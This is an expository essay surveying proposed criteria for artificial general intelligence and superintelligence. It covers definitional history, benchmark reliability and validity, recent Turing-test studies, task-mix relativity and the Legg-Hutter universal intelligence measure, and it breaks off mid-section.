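# Criteria for Measuring General Intelligence and Superintelligence in Machines

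## What is being measured, and what makes a measurement good

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system that far exceeds human ability across nearly all domains. People disagree about which humans set the human level, how many tasks make up "most", and whether tasks are the right thing to count. A criterion for AGI or ASI is a property that determines whether a system qualifies, together with a way to test for it. Researchers have proposed many criteria, and a system can meet one but fail another.

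### Where the two terms came from

The idea of superintelligence is older than the phrase AGI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design even better machines. This is a very high bar, because a machine fails to meet it if the cleverest person can keep up with it in even one intellectual activity.

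The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper about weapons, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used the phrase for AI that would match or outdo the human brain "in complexity and speed", could acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could do the work of a human mind in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. Gubrud worried about a war economy that runs itself, so the definition depended mostly on usefulness. The system did not have to be conscious or work like a brain, as long as it could replace a person in running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. Gubrud also guessed that real systems would be only roughly human-like and would surpass humans without passing through a stage of human equivalence.

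Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with the same phrase without knowing of Gubrud's paper. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls editing a book with Cassio Pennachin "in 2002 or so" under the provisional title "Real AI". He emailed friends for a less provocative title, and Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper which Legg co-wrote, dates the coinage to 2001. Goertzel and Pennachin's book came out in November 2006. It describes AGI as a system with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems in varied contexts, and can learn to solve problems it did not know about when its makers built it. This definition centers on learning and, unlike Gubrud's, does not involve replacing workers, so the term had two meanings before many people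 used it. Goertzel concedes that "general" is a weakness in the name, since no real system will ever be totally general.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up Good's idea under the name "superintelligence". Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Those fields include dealing with people and showing good judgement, as well as creative work in science. The definition excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they are worse than a single brain at many things, such as holding a real-time conversation. In the better-known wording of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

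Those three wordings differ in meaning. Good compared the machine with the cleverest person at every activity. Bostrom in 1998 kept the best brains as the comparison but allowed a few exceptions. The 2014 version drops "best" and adds "of interest", without specifying which humans count or who picks the domains. None of them puts a number on "far", "much" or "greatly".

### Definition, test and threshold

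Arguments about AGI are difficult partly because they mix up definitions, tests and thresholds. A definition states what the property is, a test is a procedure for looking for it, and a threshold sets how much of it is enough. For a driving licence, the property is the ability to drive safely without supervision, the test is a drive on public roads with an examiner, and the threshold is, say, no dangerous mistakes and at most fifteen small ones. Someone can accept the definition but think the route is too easy, or accept the route but think fifteen small mistakes are too many.

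Good's definition includes a threshold but no test for whether a machine meets it. AI researchers usually test systems with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers but no threshold. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) breaks a benchmark down into the phenomenon, the task and the metric. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. A system's GSM8K score is a percentage, and someone must still decide what percentage is enough for a given purpose and defend that choice.

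Benchmarks often rest on contested definitions too. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Ruler makers don't need to define length because everyone already agrees on what it is. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts this with benchmarks, which measure abstract properties indirectly and without a settled unit, so their makers need to define the concept first.

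"AGI" has no universally accepted definition. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluation, notes that the term can mean high performance across diverse tasks or the ability to accumulate and recombine skills. A system could have the first with little of the second. People may therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about the 2026 announcements that AGI had arrived.

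### Reliability and validity

Psychologists have spent a century on the problem of measuring things nobody can see, and AI researchers have borrowed their vocabulary.

Reliability is consistency. A driving test is reliable if the same driver gets much the same result on another day and from another examiner. AI output is partly random, so the same system can do a long task well once and badly the next time. Human or automated markers may also disagree over an answer, a problem psychologists study as inter-rater reliability. Small differences in how a tester words the instructions can change the result too. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compares some of the model rankings with those from HELM, an earlier large benchmark study. The comparison uses a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put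 the models in the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.74 on ten benchmarks. It averaged 0.25 on four others, where models wrote free text that had to match a label exactly, probably because HELM's instructions included worked examples and the newer study's did not. Only three models appeared in both datasets, so the exact figures deserve little trust, but the pattern is familiar.

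Few benchmark authors report this kind of variation. Bean and colleagues found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Reliability was hard to achieve even in their own review, where two experts coded the same 46 papers and their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the property it is said to measure. A driving test in an empty car park could be perfectly reliable yet measure little beyond steering. One way to check validity is to compare tests. Scores on two tests of the same property should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and more closely than scores on tests of different properties (discriminant validity).

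When Desai and colleagues ran this check across their whole collection, rankings on "reasoning" benchmarks agreed with rankings on "knowledge" benchmarks about as well as with rankings on other "reasoning" benchmarks. In a subset of benchmarks chosen to separate format from content, a shared answer format (such as multiple choice, or free text marked by another AI model) predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. The accuracy score on BBQ, a popular test of social bias, tracked reasoning tests more closely than it tracked other tests of bias. BBQ's items suggest why. In one, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The right answer is that the passage gives no way to tell. A model may pick John because it is biased or just because it reasons badly.

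Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a single broad ability could explain some of this overlap. If that ability raises a model's scores on everything, knowledge and reasoning rankings will agree even when each test measures exactly what it is supposed to. Height and arm length are also correlated in people, even when both are measured accurately. The overlap is therefore weak evidence against any particular reasoning test, but much stronger evidence against treating a high reasoning score and a high knowledge score as two separate signs of generality.

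Coverage is the share of the property that the test samples. Psychologists call it content validity and usually treat it as part of construct validity, but it deserves separate attention here because a claim of *general* intelligence is mostly a claim about breadth. A driving test on a dry morning, for example, leaves out night driving, ice and motorways. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) asks whether an evaluation covers the full scope of the property or only an easily measurable subset. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a school mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that work out neatly by hand. A model's score on AIME problems would therefore not predict how well it handles large, awkward numbers. Looking at whole abilities, Burnell and colleagues see large gaps in existing benchmarks for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition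 (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking).

Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts performance outside the test. For a driving test, the evidence would be that people who pass later have fewer crashes than people who fail would have had. Most users of AI ultimately want this kind of validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that they care about a mathematics score because the system may end up filing taxes or pricing insurance. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used complete real-world tasks.

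A test can also lose its validity when it is given to a different kind of candidate. A driving examiner does not check whether a learner knows that a child may follow a ball into the road, because nearly every human who can merge and park knows that. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, makes the same point about vocabulary, which intelligence tests use because it correlates with other abilities in people. A machine trained on a vast amount of text can be expected to have a huge vocabulary, but it may lack those other abilities. Roitblat's conclusion that human intelligence tests have no validity for machines seems too strong, since a test could be validated for machines by showing that it predicts what they later do. That would require new evidence from machines, because human results cannot show whether the test works for them.

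### The working vocabulary

A few more terms come up whenever someone reports a result.

A human baseline is the set of scores that a stated group of people achieved on the same tasks as the machine, under the same conditions. "Above human level" means little without one, because the people might be experts, students or whoever answered an online advertisement. Bean and colleagues found a comparison with humans in 32.4% of the benchmarks they reviewed.

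The harness is the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions during a test. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting the model with what the harness adds to concluding that a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, partly because developers often do not disclose its parts and partly because people will use the whole system. The resulting score belongs to the model and harness together, so a new harness can raise it with no change to the model.

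Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. *Quantifying construct validity* treats it as a problem of reliability, while Burnell and colleagues list it under construct validity. The second classification seems right, because a model that has memorised the answers may get the same high score every time, even though that score measures memory rather than the ability being tested.

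A test is saturated when top scores are so high that it no longer distinguishes between systems. As a working measure, Desai and colleagues used the gap between the rescaled scores of the best model and the middle one, and they dropped four of their 56 benchmarks because that gap was under 0.05.

### What a good criterion needs

Five requirements follow from all this. They apply to definitions, tests and thresholds alike, though not always with equal force.

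1. It can be tested. Somebody must be able to say in advance what observation would count against a system. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, asks that a definition be operational and falsifiable, and notes how hard this is for the psychologist David Wechsler's account of intelligence as the capacity to act purposefully, think rationally and deal effectively with one's environment. It reads well, but it is not obvious what a machine would have to do to fail it.

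2. It covers what it claims to cover. A criterion that samples only written questions with known answers may be a fine criterion for something narrower than general intelligence. Its authors can repair it by testing more or by claiming less.

3. A system cannot pass it by a shortcut. Roitblat's example is a chessboard with two opposite corners cut off, leaving 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes cover it? A program might try every arrangement and correctly answer no. A better solver notices that each domino covers one square of each colour, and that the missing corners were the same colour, so the count can never come out even. The two answers are identical, and only the second method settles a board of any size. Roitblat takes this to show that success never reveals the method behind it. Strictly that is true, but a tester can follow up with a much larger board, where trying everything takes too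 long, and most of the craft of test design lies in finding that second question.

4. It does not shift after the fact. Elaine Rich defined AI as the study of making computers do things at which, for the moment, people are better. Under that definition every success removes itself from the list. Chess is a harder case. Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1979 that winning at chess would require general intelligence, and programs then won by searching through possible moves. Dropping chess as a test after that was reasonable, because the result had exposed a shortcut. It would have been a different matter to keep the test, admit that the program had passed fairly, and then raise the threshold or rewrite the definition. The same rule forbids lowering a threshold to meet a system that just missed it.

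5. It can still tell systems apart above human level. Many tests cannot. The Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, works best for machines at or below human ability, as Ng observes, since being far better than a person is no help in passing for one. The difficulty extends to anything that people mark by hand. Every judge has some margin of error, and once two systems differ by less than that margin the judge's scores cannot rank them, however large the difference may turn out to be in use.

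## Choosing the property that counts as general intelligence

Researchers have defended at least seven properties as the mark of general intelligence. The table lists the best-known defenders of each and the kind of evidence that would count against a system.

| Property | Defenders | What would count against a system |
|---|---|---|
| Passing for human in conversation | Alan Turing | Interrogators pick out the machine more easily than a human impostor |
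| Achieving goals in many environments | Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter | It does well in one kind of environment and badly in most others |
| Matching the range of human abilities | Herbert Simon and Allen Newell; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind | It lacks an ordinary mental ability, such as remembering last week |
| Doing most paid work | Nils Nilsson; OpenAI | People still do a large share of jobs better |
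| Learning new skills efficiently | François Chollet | It needs far more practice than a person to reach the same skill |
| Adapting under limited resources | Pei Wang | It copes only with problems its builders prepared it for |
| Creating explanatory knowledge | David Deutsch | It predicts well but never finds a new explanation |

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions of general intelligence by whether a system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count. The tasks can be all tasks, the important ones, the ones people can do, or the important ones people can do.

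Whether a test measures what a system can already do or what it can learn affects which systems count as generally intelligent. A six-year-old child can do hardly any paid work but can learn most of it, so the child fails a test of current ability but passes a test of learning. A system that handles most office jobs after seeing millions of examples of each, and learns nothing after its release, passes the first test and fails the second.

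Explaining an observation is a separate requirement from predicting it. A tide table, for example, predicts high water without explaining it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) defines an AI scientist as an agent that experiments on the real world and forms models that "predict and explain what is observed".

### Adapting under limited resources

Wang, a computer scientist, defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". According to *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022), such a system is finite, open and works in real time. It lacks the memory to store everything and the time to process it. Tasks that nobody prepared it for can arrive, even while it is busy with something else. To adapt, it has to use past experience to predict what comes next and divide its limited resources among a constant stream of demands.

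Under this definition, a program that plays perfect noughts and crosses from a stored table of moves has no intelligence, because it already has all the knowledge it will ever need. That sounds odd if intelligence means getting the right answer, but more reasonable if it means coping when the answer isn't known.

Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, builds on Wang and describes AGI as an "artificial scientist", a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such a system must choose priorities, plan and perform useful experiments, learn cause and effect, and balance learning new things against using what it already knows. A system that could answer any exam question but not decide what to investigate next would not meet this definition.

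Bennett also objects to calling software intelligent on its own. Success depends on the program (f₁), the hardware that runs it (f₂) and the environment (f₃), which includes the person who decides whether the result is good enough. Bennett writes this as f₃(f₂(f₁)). Changing the hardware or the judge can make a successful program fail, just as changing the harness can.

### Passing for human in conversation

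Turing proposed the imitation game in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. *Who are you?* (2026) describes the original design, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a woman and with a man pretending to be her. A machine then takes the man's place. The machine passes if it fools the interrogator as often as the man did. Turing separately predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. Many people have since treated this prediction as the criterion for passing.

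Recent experimenters usually drop the man and the woman. In their three-party version, an interrogator talks to a person and a machine at the same time and must pick the person, so the machine would win 50% of the time if the interrogator guessed. In the two-party version, the interrogator talks to one partner and labels it as human or machine. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, OpenAI's GPT-4o passed as human in 77% of two-party conversations, compared with 71% for real people. The three-party version is harder for the machine because the interrogator can compare it with a real person and knows that exactly one of them is a machine.

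For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers and analysed 1,023 games of up to five minutes. They told some models only to convince the interrogator that they were human, and told others to also adopt the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak machine. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator judged the machine to be the human.

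| System | Undergraduates | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 used the persona, interrogators picked it as the human over the real person almost three times in four. Without the persona, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA, and interrogators were right 64% of the time. That rate is low enough to meet Turing's forecast but not the 50% standard, so whether GPT-4.5 passed without the persona depends on which of the two is used.

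Interrogators still could not reliably identify the machine when they had more time. Jones and Bergen tested the newer GPT-5 in another 396 games, each lasting fifteen minutes, and it also reached a win rate of at least 50%.

There is less evidence from other settings. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a test in Finnish in which the researchers expected judges to do better than chance. Over 36 games, the judges were right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. That is consistent with guessing, but the sample is so small that it is also consistent with judges who are right almost two thirds of the time. Machines were less convincing in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges took real English speakers for human 86.7% of the time, and the best machine 37.8%. The systems tested included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so newer ones may do better.

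Passing the Turing test shows less than people once expected, partly because of what interrogators ask. Turing wanted the machine to imitate people in "almost any one of the fields of human endeavor". Jones and Bergen found small talk in 61% of games and questions about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Interrogators often based their verdicts on writing style, and some chose a witness as the human *because* it made a mistake. Bergen concludes in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

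The 73% result supports Bergen. If a machine behaved exactly like the people it played against, it would win half its games. GPT-4.5 did much better, which suggests it fitted the interrogators' idea of a person better than real people did.

The interrogators may also just be bad at telling humans from machines. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, distinguish text that contains no clue to its source from text whose clues the reader misses. They collected answers to short stories about topics such as deception and irony, paired a human answer with an AI one, and asked more than 3,800 people to tell them apart. On a scale where 0 means guessing, people scored 1.10 to 1.36 against GPT-4 but only 0.27 to 0.77 against GPT-5. GPT-5 scored about 2 as the interrogator. A simple statistical model that used features such as length, typos and punctuation still separated human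 answers from GPT-5's with 92.5% accuracy, which suggests that people missed most of the clues in the text.

These were single written answers, so the figures may not carry over to live chat. Even a perfect detector would reveal little about intelligence, because a machine can reason as well as people do and still be identified by its punctuation. A pass is good evidence that a machine can be mistaken for a person in a short chat, which matters a lot for fraud. Expert interrogators with hours to spend could test reasoning properly, but they would then be setting an exam, and it is not clear what having the machine pose as a person would add.

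### Whether people are the right yardstick

One of the oldest definitions on the list equates general intelligence with the range of problems that humans can handle. In a 1958 speech that Roitblat quotes, Simon and Newell predicted that machines would come to handle problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, think this range is a poor model of generality because human ability is specialised. Evolution shaped people for the tasks that mattered to survival, and people rarely notice the tasks they cannot do.

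Goldfeder and colleagues use chess as their main example, concluding that Magnus Carlsen is good at it only by human standards. He may be the best human player in history, yet computers beat him easily, and writing a program that does so is not especially difficult. Walking seems easier than chess to people because evolution equipped them for it, but chess turned out to be much easier for computers.

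They then ask whether anyone could build what a definition describes, whether the definition is consistent, and whether anyone could measure progress towards it. They reject definitions that cover every computable task because no one could build a system that meets them, as its finite energy would leave almost none for each of infinitely many tasks. They reject human-centred definitions as inconsistent because these count a specialised ability as general. They argue that task-based definitions are hard to assess because the list of tasks keeps growing.

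Their replacement is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI system could learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They expect separate specialized systems to do better than a single system that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry.

Hassabis and Elon Musk had already objected to the claim that people are not general, saying that it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, the brain can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough of these, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That seems right, but defenders of AGI can drop the claim about unlimited brains without weakening their case much, because "general"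 rarely means "all". A general hospital does not treat every disease, but it treats a wider range than an eye clinic does.

The chess example is also about peak performance, whereas generality is about breadth. A chess program plays better than Carlsen but, unlike him, can't discuss the game afterwards. Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method beats the others on average across all possible problems. Most of those problems have no pattern to learn, so the theorem doesn't rule out one system that is good at everything people need, though a specialist may still do each job more efficiently.

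SAI's definition also depends partly on people. Half of it is about exceeding them at the things they can do. The other half depends on which tasks are useful, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave "utility" undefined. A tester measuring learning speed must still choose which new tasks to time, so the problem of the endless list comes back. Their case against limiting tests to what humans can do is strong, and it matters most for superintelligence, but their case against using people as a reference point is much weaker.

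### Whether "general" needs a stated mix of tasks

Someone who defines general intelligence without using humans as the standard still has to say which tasks count and how often each comes up. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that calling a system general without specifying both is meaningless.

Majumdar starts with a set of tasks, a probability distribution over them (the "mix"), a way of scoring, and a budget of computing, memory, time and tools. A system is AGI only relative to these, and it must satisfy nine axioms, including transfer between tasks, robustness and well-calibrated confidence. The most important axiom for the argument is breadth. For a task τ drawn at random from the mix, it requires

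P(score on τ ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

where θ is the pass mark and δ is the tolerated failure rate. If δ is 0.05, the system may fail on 5% of tasks.

The next step is to show that the verdict depends on the mix of tasks. Almost any system does well on one task and badly on another, so it would pass a test made up only of the first and fail one made up only of the second. This proves that the mix has to be specified. But nobody would propose a single task as a test of breadth, so the proof doesn't show that sensible mixes would give different verdicts.

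Majumdar then argues that the verdict is fragile. If a share η of the task mix is replaced with a task that a passing system fails, and η is greater than the tolerance δ, the system no longer has enough breadth. Majumdar describes this as failure under "arbitrarily small" changes, but the theorem only covers changes larger than δ. With a 5% tolerance, a system that never fails on the original mix still passes after any change of up to 5%. A system that already fails on 4% of tasks can tolerate a change of only about 1%, so the verdict is fragile near the pass mark, as in any exam.

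One could avoid choosing a particular mix of tasks by requiring a good average score under every possible mix. Since one possible mix contains only the system's worst task, this amounts to requiring a good score on every task. Majumdar accepts that this standard makes sense formally but rejects it as too brittle, because adding one impossible task to the set would make every system fail.

A further theorem shows that no finite test can settle the question for all possible mixes of tasks. The difficulty is again in distinguishing systems with similar failure rates. A hundred random tasks will almost certainly distinguish a system that never fails from one that fails 6% of the time, but distinguishing a 5% failure rate from a 5.1% rate takes vastly more tasks.

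The last step uses Rice's theorem, a computer science result that no program can read the code of every other program and always decide correctly whether it has a given property of behaviour. Majumdar concludes that no procedure can certify AGI without error, and that a system cannot certify itself. But a tester usually wants reasonable confidence about one system, which the theorem does not rule out. The proof also has a gap, because Rice's theorem is about programs with no time limit, while Majumdar's definition includes a budget. If the budget limits running time and the set of tasks is finite, a tester can in principle run the system on every task and check the results.

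The claim "This system is AGI" is incomplete until someone specifies the tasks, their weights, the scoring and the budget. A forecast of when AGI will arrive is meaningful if the forecaster specifies these things, although Majumdar calls such forecasts category errors. The forecaster can also specify a range of acceptable task mixes and require the system to pass under each one.

Some systems can be compared without weighting the tasks. Bennett ranks one system above another if it completes every task the other completes and at least one more. Its success rate is then at least as high however the tasks are weighted. But this ranking often cannot order two systems. If a machine can prove theorems that no person can prove but cannot tidy a kitchen, neither it nor a person ranks higher. The ranking also requires a specified set of tasks.

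### Keeping only what a system could not do without

*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) looks for the properties that any general intelligence must have. People are the only known example, so it is easy to mistake a human peculiarity for a requirement. Bakshi therefore applies a necessity rule, which keeps a property only if a system without it could not acquire and use skills across some non-trivial class of domains, even with enough time and information. Each property must also be independent of the others, belong to its own level of description, and have support from at least two research traditions. Bakshi began with thirty candidates and merged them into twenty-three.

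Embodiment is a good property to test the rule on. Bakshi claims that a body, with its physical limits and its constant link between sensing and moving, helps form the concepts that intelligence uses. This is a stronger claim than that a machine needs arms to lift things. The evidence includes patients who make poor decisions after losing access to bodily signals, even though they can still reason logically.

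Applying the rule requires naming a class of tasks that a system would fail without this kind of bodily history. Housework seems the obvious candidate. Bakshi describes robots that learn most of their concepts from text and images and only afterwards learn to move, the reverse of the order in which children learn. The reversed order is not itself a failure. If such a robot learned to make coffee in any kitchen, it would have done so without the childhood that the claim treats as essential. If robots of this kind kept failing in ways that others raised on physical experience did not, the claim would gain support.

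Bakshi's other arguments do not provide the missing support. Laws against assault assume that people have bodies, but this assumption concerns who can be a victim or a defendant, not who can learn. Bakshi also predicts that no single advance will bring proportional gains in both physical tasks and abstract reasoning within one generation of models. If this is correct, it would suggest that the two abilities are separate, but leave open whether general intelligence needs both.

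Bakshi concedes that the evidence doesn't establish that a system needs a body to be generally intelligent, and that the case for requiring embodiment is weaker than the case for requiring causal reasoning. Embodiment stays on the list anyway, though under a strict reading of the rule it should be removed until someone can name the tasks that depend on it.

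## Scoring performance across all computable tasks

One answer to Majumdar's demand for a stated mix of tasks is to include every task that a computer could in principle run. Legg and Hutter (2007) do this in *Universal Intelligence*. They condensed a large collection of informal definitions of intelligence into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then defined each part of that phrase mathematically. The Legg-Hutter score is an agent's expected reward summed over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more.

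### Building the score

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program, an animal or a person. An environment is whatever the agent acts on. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. Mathematically, both are rules that assign probabilities given everything that has happened so far. The agent π gives the probability of each possible next action, and the environment μ gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.

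The reward takes the place of a stated goal. A machine, like a dog, may not understand instructions, so the tester rewards the right behaviour and leaves the agent to work out what that is. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess.

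V is the total reward an agent can expect in one environment. In an endless game, this total could be infinite. The usual remedy is to shrink later rewards by a fixed factor at each step, but that limits how far ahead it is worth planning. With a factor of 0.95, the limit is about 20 steps, which is too few for some tasks. Legg and Hutter instead allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. The coin game would qualify if the prize were 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. V would then be 0.5 for an agent that always guesses one head and 0.25 for an agent that always guesses two.

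Legg and Hutter next combine the V values from different environments. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter base the weights on Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object on a chosen universal computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it. A string of a trillion random bits almost certainly has a K of around a trillion, because no program much shorter than the string can print it. For an environment, K is roughly the length of the shortest program that simulates it.

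Each environment has a weight of 2^(−K), so every extra bit halves the weight. This is also the probability of producing that shortest program by tossing a coin for each bit. The score of agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum covers every computable environment μ whose total reward stays within the limit.

Simpler environments count for more because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests depend on this principle. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight so that agents that prefer simple explanations do better on average. Simple environments are not necessarily easy, though. An environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent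 does is easy, but it has a high K if its rules are elaborate.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low under this formula, because the rules of chess take many bits to describe and Deep Blue can't do anything else. A crude program that records which action has brought the highest reward after each observation scores higher, because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter did not know how people would score, but thought humans might not do much better than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain specialises in information from the human senses.

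### The agent with the highest score

Hutter had already described AIXI, the agent that maximises the score. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the one it is in. Each hypothesis starts with the weight 2^(−K), and AIXI updates these weights by Bayes' rule after each observation. It then considers every possible sequence of future actions and responses, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, because an unfamiliar action that is likely to reveal something useful already has a high expected reward.

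AIXI has the highest weighted average score across environments, but it does not do best in every one. Legg and Hutter imagine a stranger who gives a player $10 each time the player says "yes", but shoots any player who says it in the thirteenth round. A player not intelligent enough to notice that "yes" earns money might say "no" in that round and survive, even though "yes" was the intelligent answer given the previous twelve rounds.

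AIXI's top score is weaker evidence for the measure than it seems. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls the result unsurprising, because the score is defined as an agent's value in the same weighted mixture of environments that AIXI uses for planning. AIXI would therefore rank first whether or not the score measured intelligence. A version of AIXI that minimises reward gets the lowest score.

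### Changing the reference machine

Suppose there are only three environments and two agents, A and B.

| Environment | K | Weight | A's V | B's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Third | 8 bits | 1/256 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Multiplying each V by its weight and adding the results gives A about 0.238 and B about 0.185. A scores higher, even though B does better in two of the three environments, because the first environment has 79% of the total weight. B's large lead in the third adds only 0.003 to its score.

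Now suppose another reference machine has built-in instructions that make the second environment easier to program and the first harder. Their complexities swap, so the first has a K of 4 and the second a K of 2. The agents behave as before, but A now scores about 0.107 and B about 0.260, which reverses the ranking.

Programming languages differ in which environments they can describe compactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, give the example of Lisp, a language built around lists. A reference machine like Lisp would give more weight to environments that lists can describe compactly, while one like Prolog would favour environments with logical rules.

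The choice of machine can change the ranking, although it is usually defended as hardly mattering. Any universal machine can run an interpreter for any other, so switching machines changes K by at most the length of the interpreter. That difference is relatively small when K is in the billions, but the score depends on 2^(−K), and most of the weight is on environments with a small K. A change of just two bits reversed the ranking of A and B. An interpreter of 100 bits, which would be remarkably short, allows a weight to change by a factor of about 10³⁰.

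Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how strongly the score can depend on the choice of reference machine. For an AIXI built for one machine, they construct an environment in which its first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. Some reference machine gives this environment 99% of the weight. On that machine, this AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. They also prove that any computable agent, including one that does nothing, comes close to the maximum score on some machine. They call the score, which Hutter helped to invent, "entirely subjective".

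Ranking agents without weights, as Bennett does, doesn't solve the problem. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent would rank above another across all computable environments. If two agents ever act differently, some environment gives full reward for one agent's choice at that point and none for the other's.

One reply is to allow only simple reference machines. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference for highly capable agents. But nobody has found a machine that is clearly the natural choice. Leike and Hutter also consider requiring a short interpreter in each direction between the chosen machine and a trusted one. They object that someone would still have to choose the trusted machine.

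Their own figures also suggest that a limit on interpreter length would have to be very strict to exclude some bad machines. One such machine makes AIXI follow a fixed policy by assigning high probability to zero reward forever if AIXI deviates. This works as long as the policy's expected reward stays above a small threshold. If the threshold is 1/1000, the bad machine needs only about ten extra bits to run the trusted machine's programs. The interpreter for running the bad machine's programs on the trusted machine can also be fairly short if the fixed policy is simple.

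Agents could also practise before the test. Legg and Veness expect AIXI to score well on any machine if it can first train on sample environments, because it would learn what that machine's environments are like. They expect the choice of machine to still matter for weaker agents, including every agent that anyone can build.

A third option is to choose a machine that resembles the real world, perhaps with three-dimensional space and basic physics built in. This seems the best of the three, although such a machine would be hard to build and would no longer be neutral, because its designer would be choosing the task mix, much as Majumdar requires.

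Leike and Hutter's results show that different machines are not guaranteed to rank agents similarly. The results don't settle whether two ordinary machines would disagree about two real agents, but a tester can try to find out.

### Whether the score weights the right tasks

Even with an agreed reference machine, nobody can calculate the score exactly. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) point out in *Measuring universal intelligence* that the score contains two infinite sums, one over environments and one over the steps within each, and that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity (K) in general.

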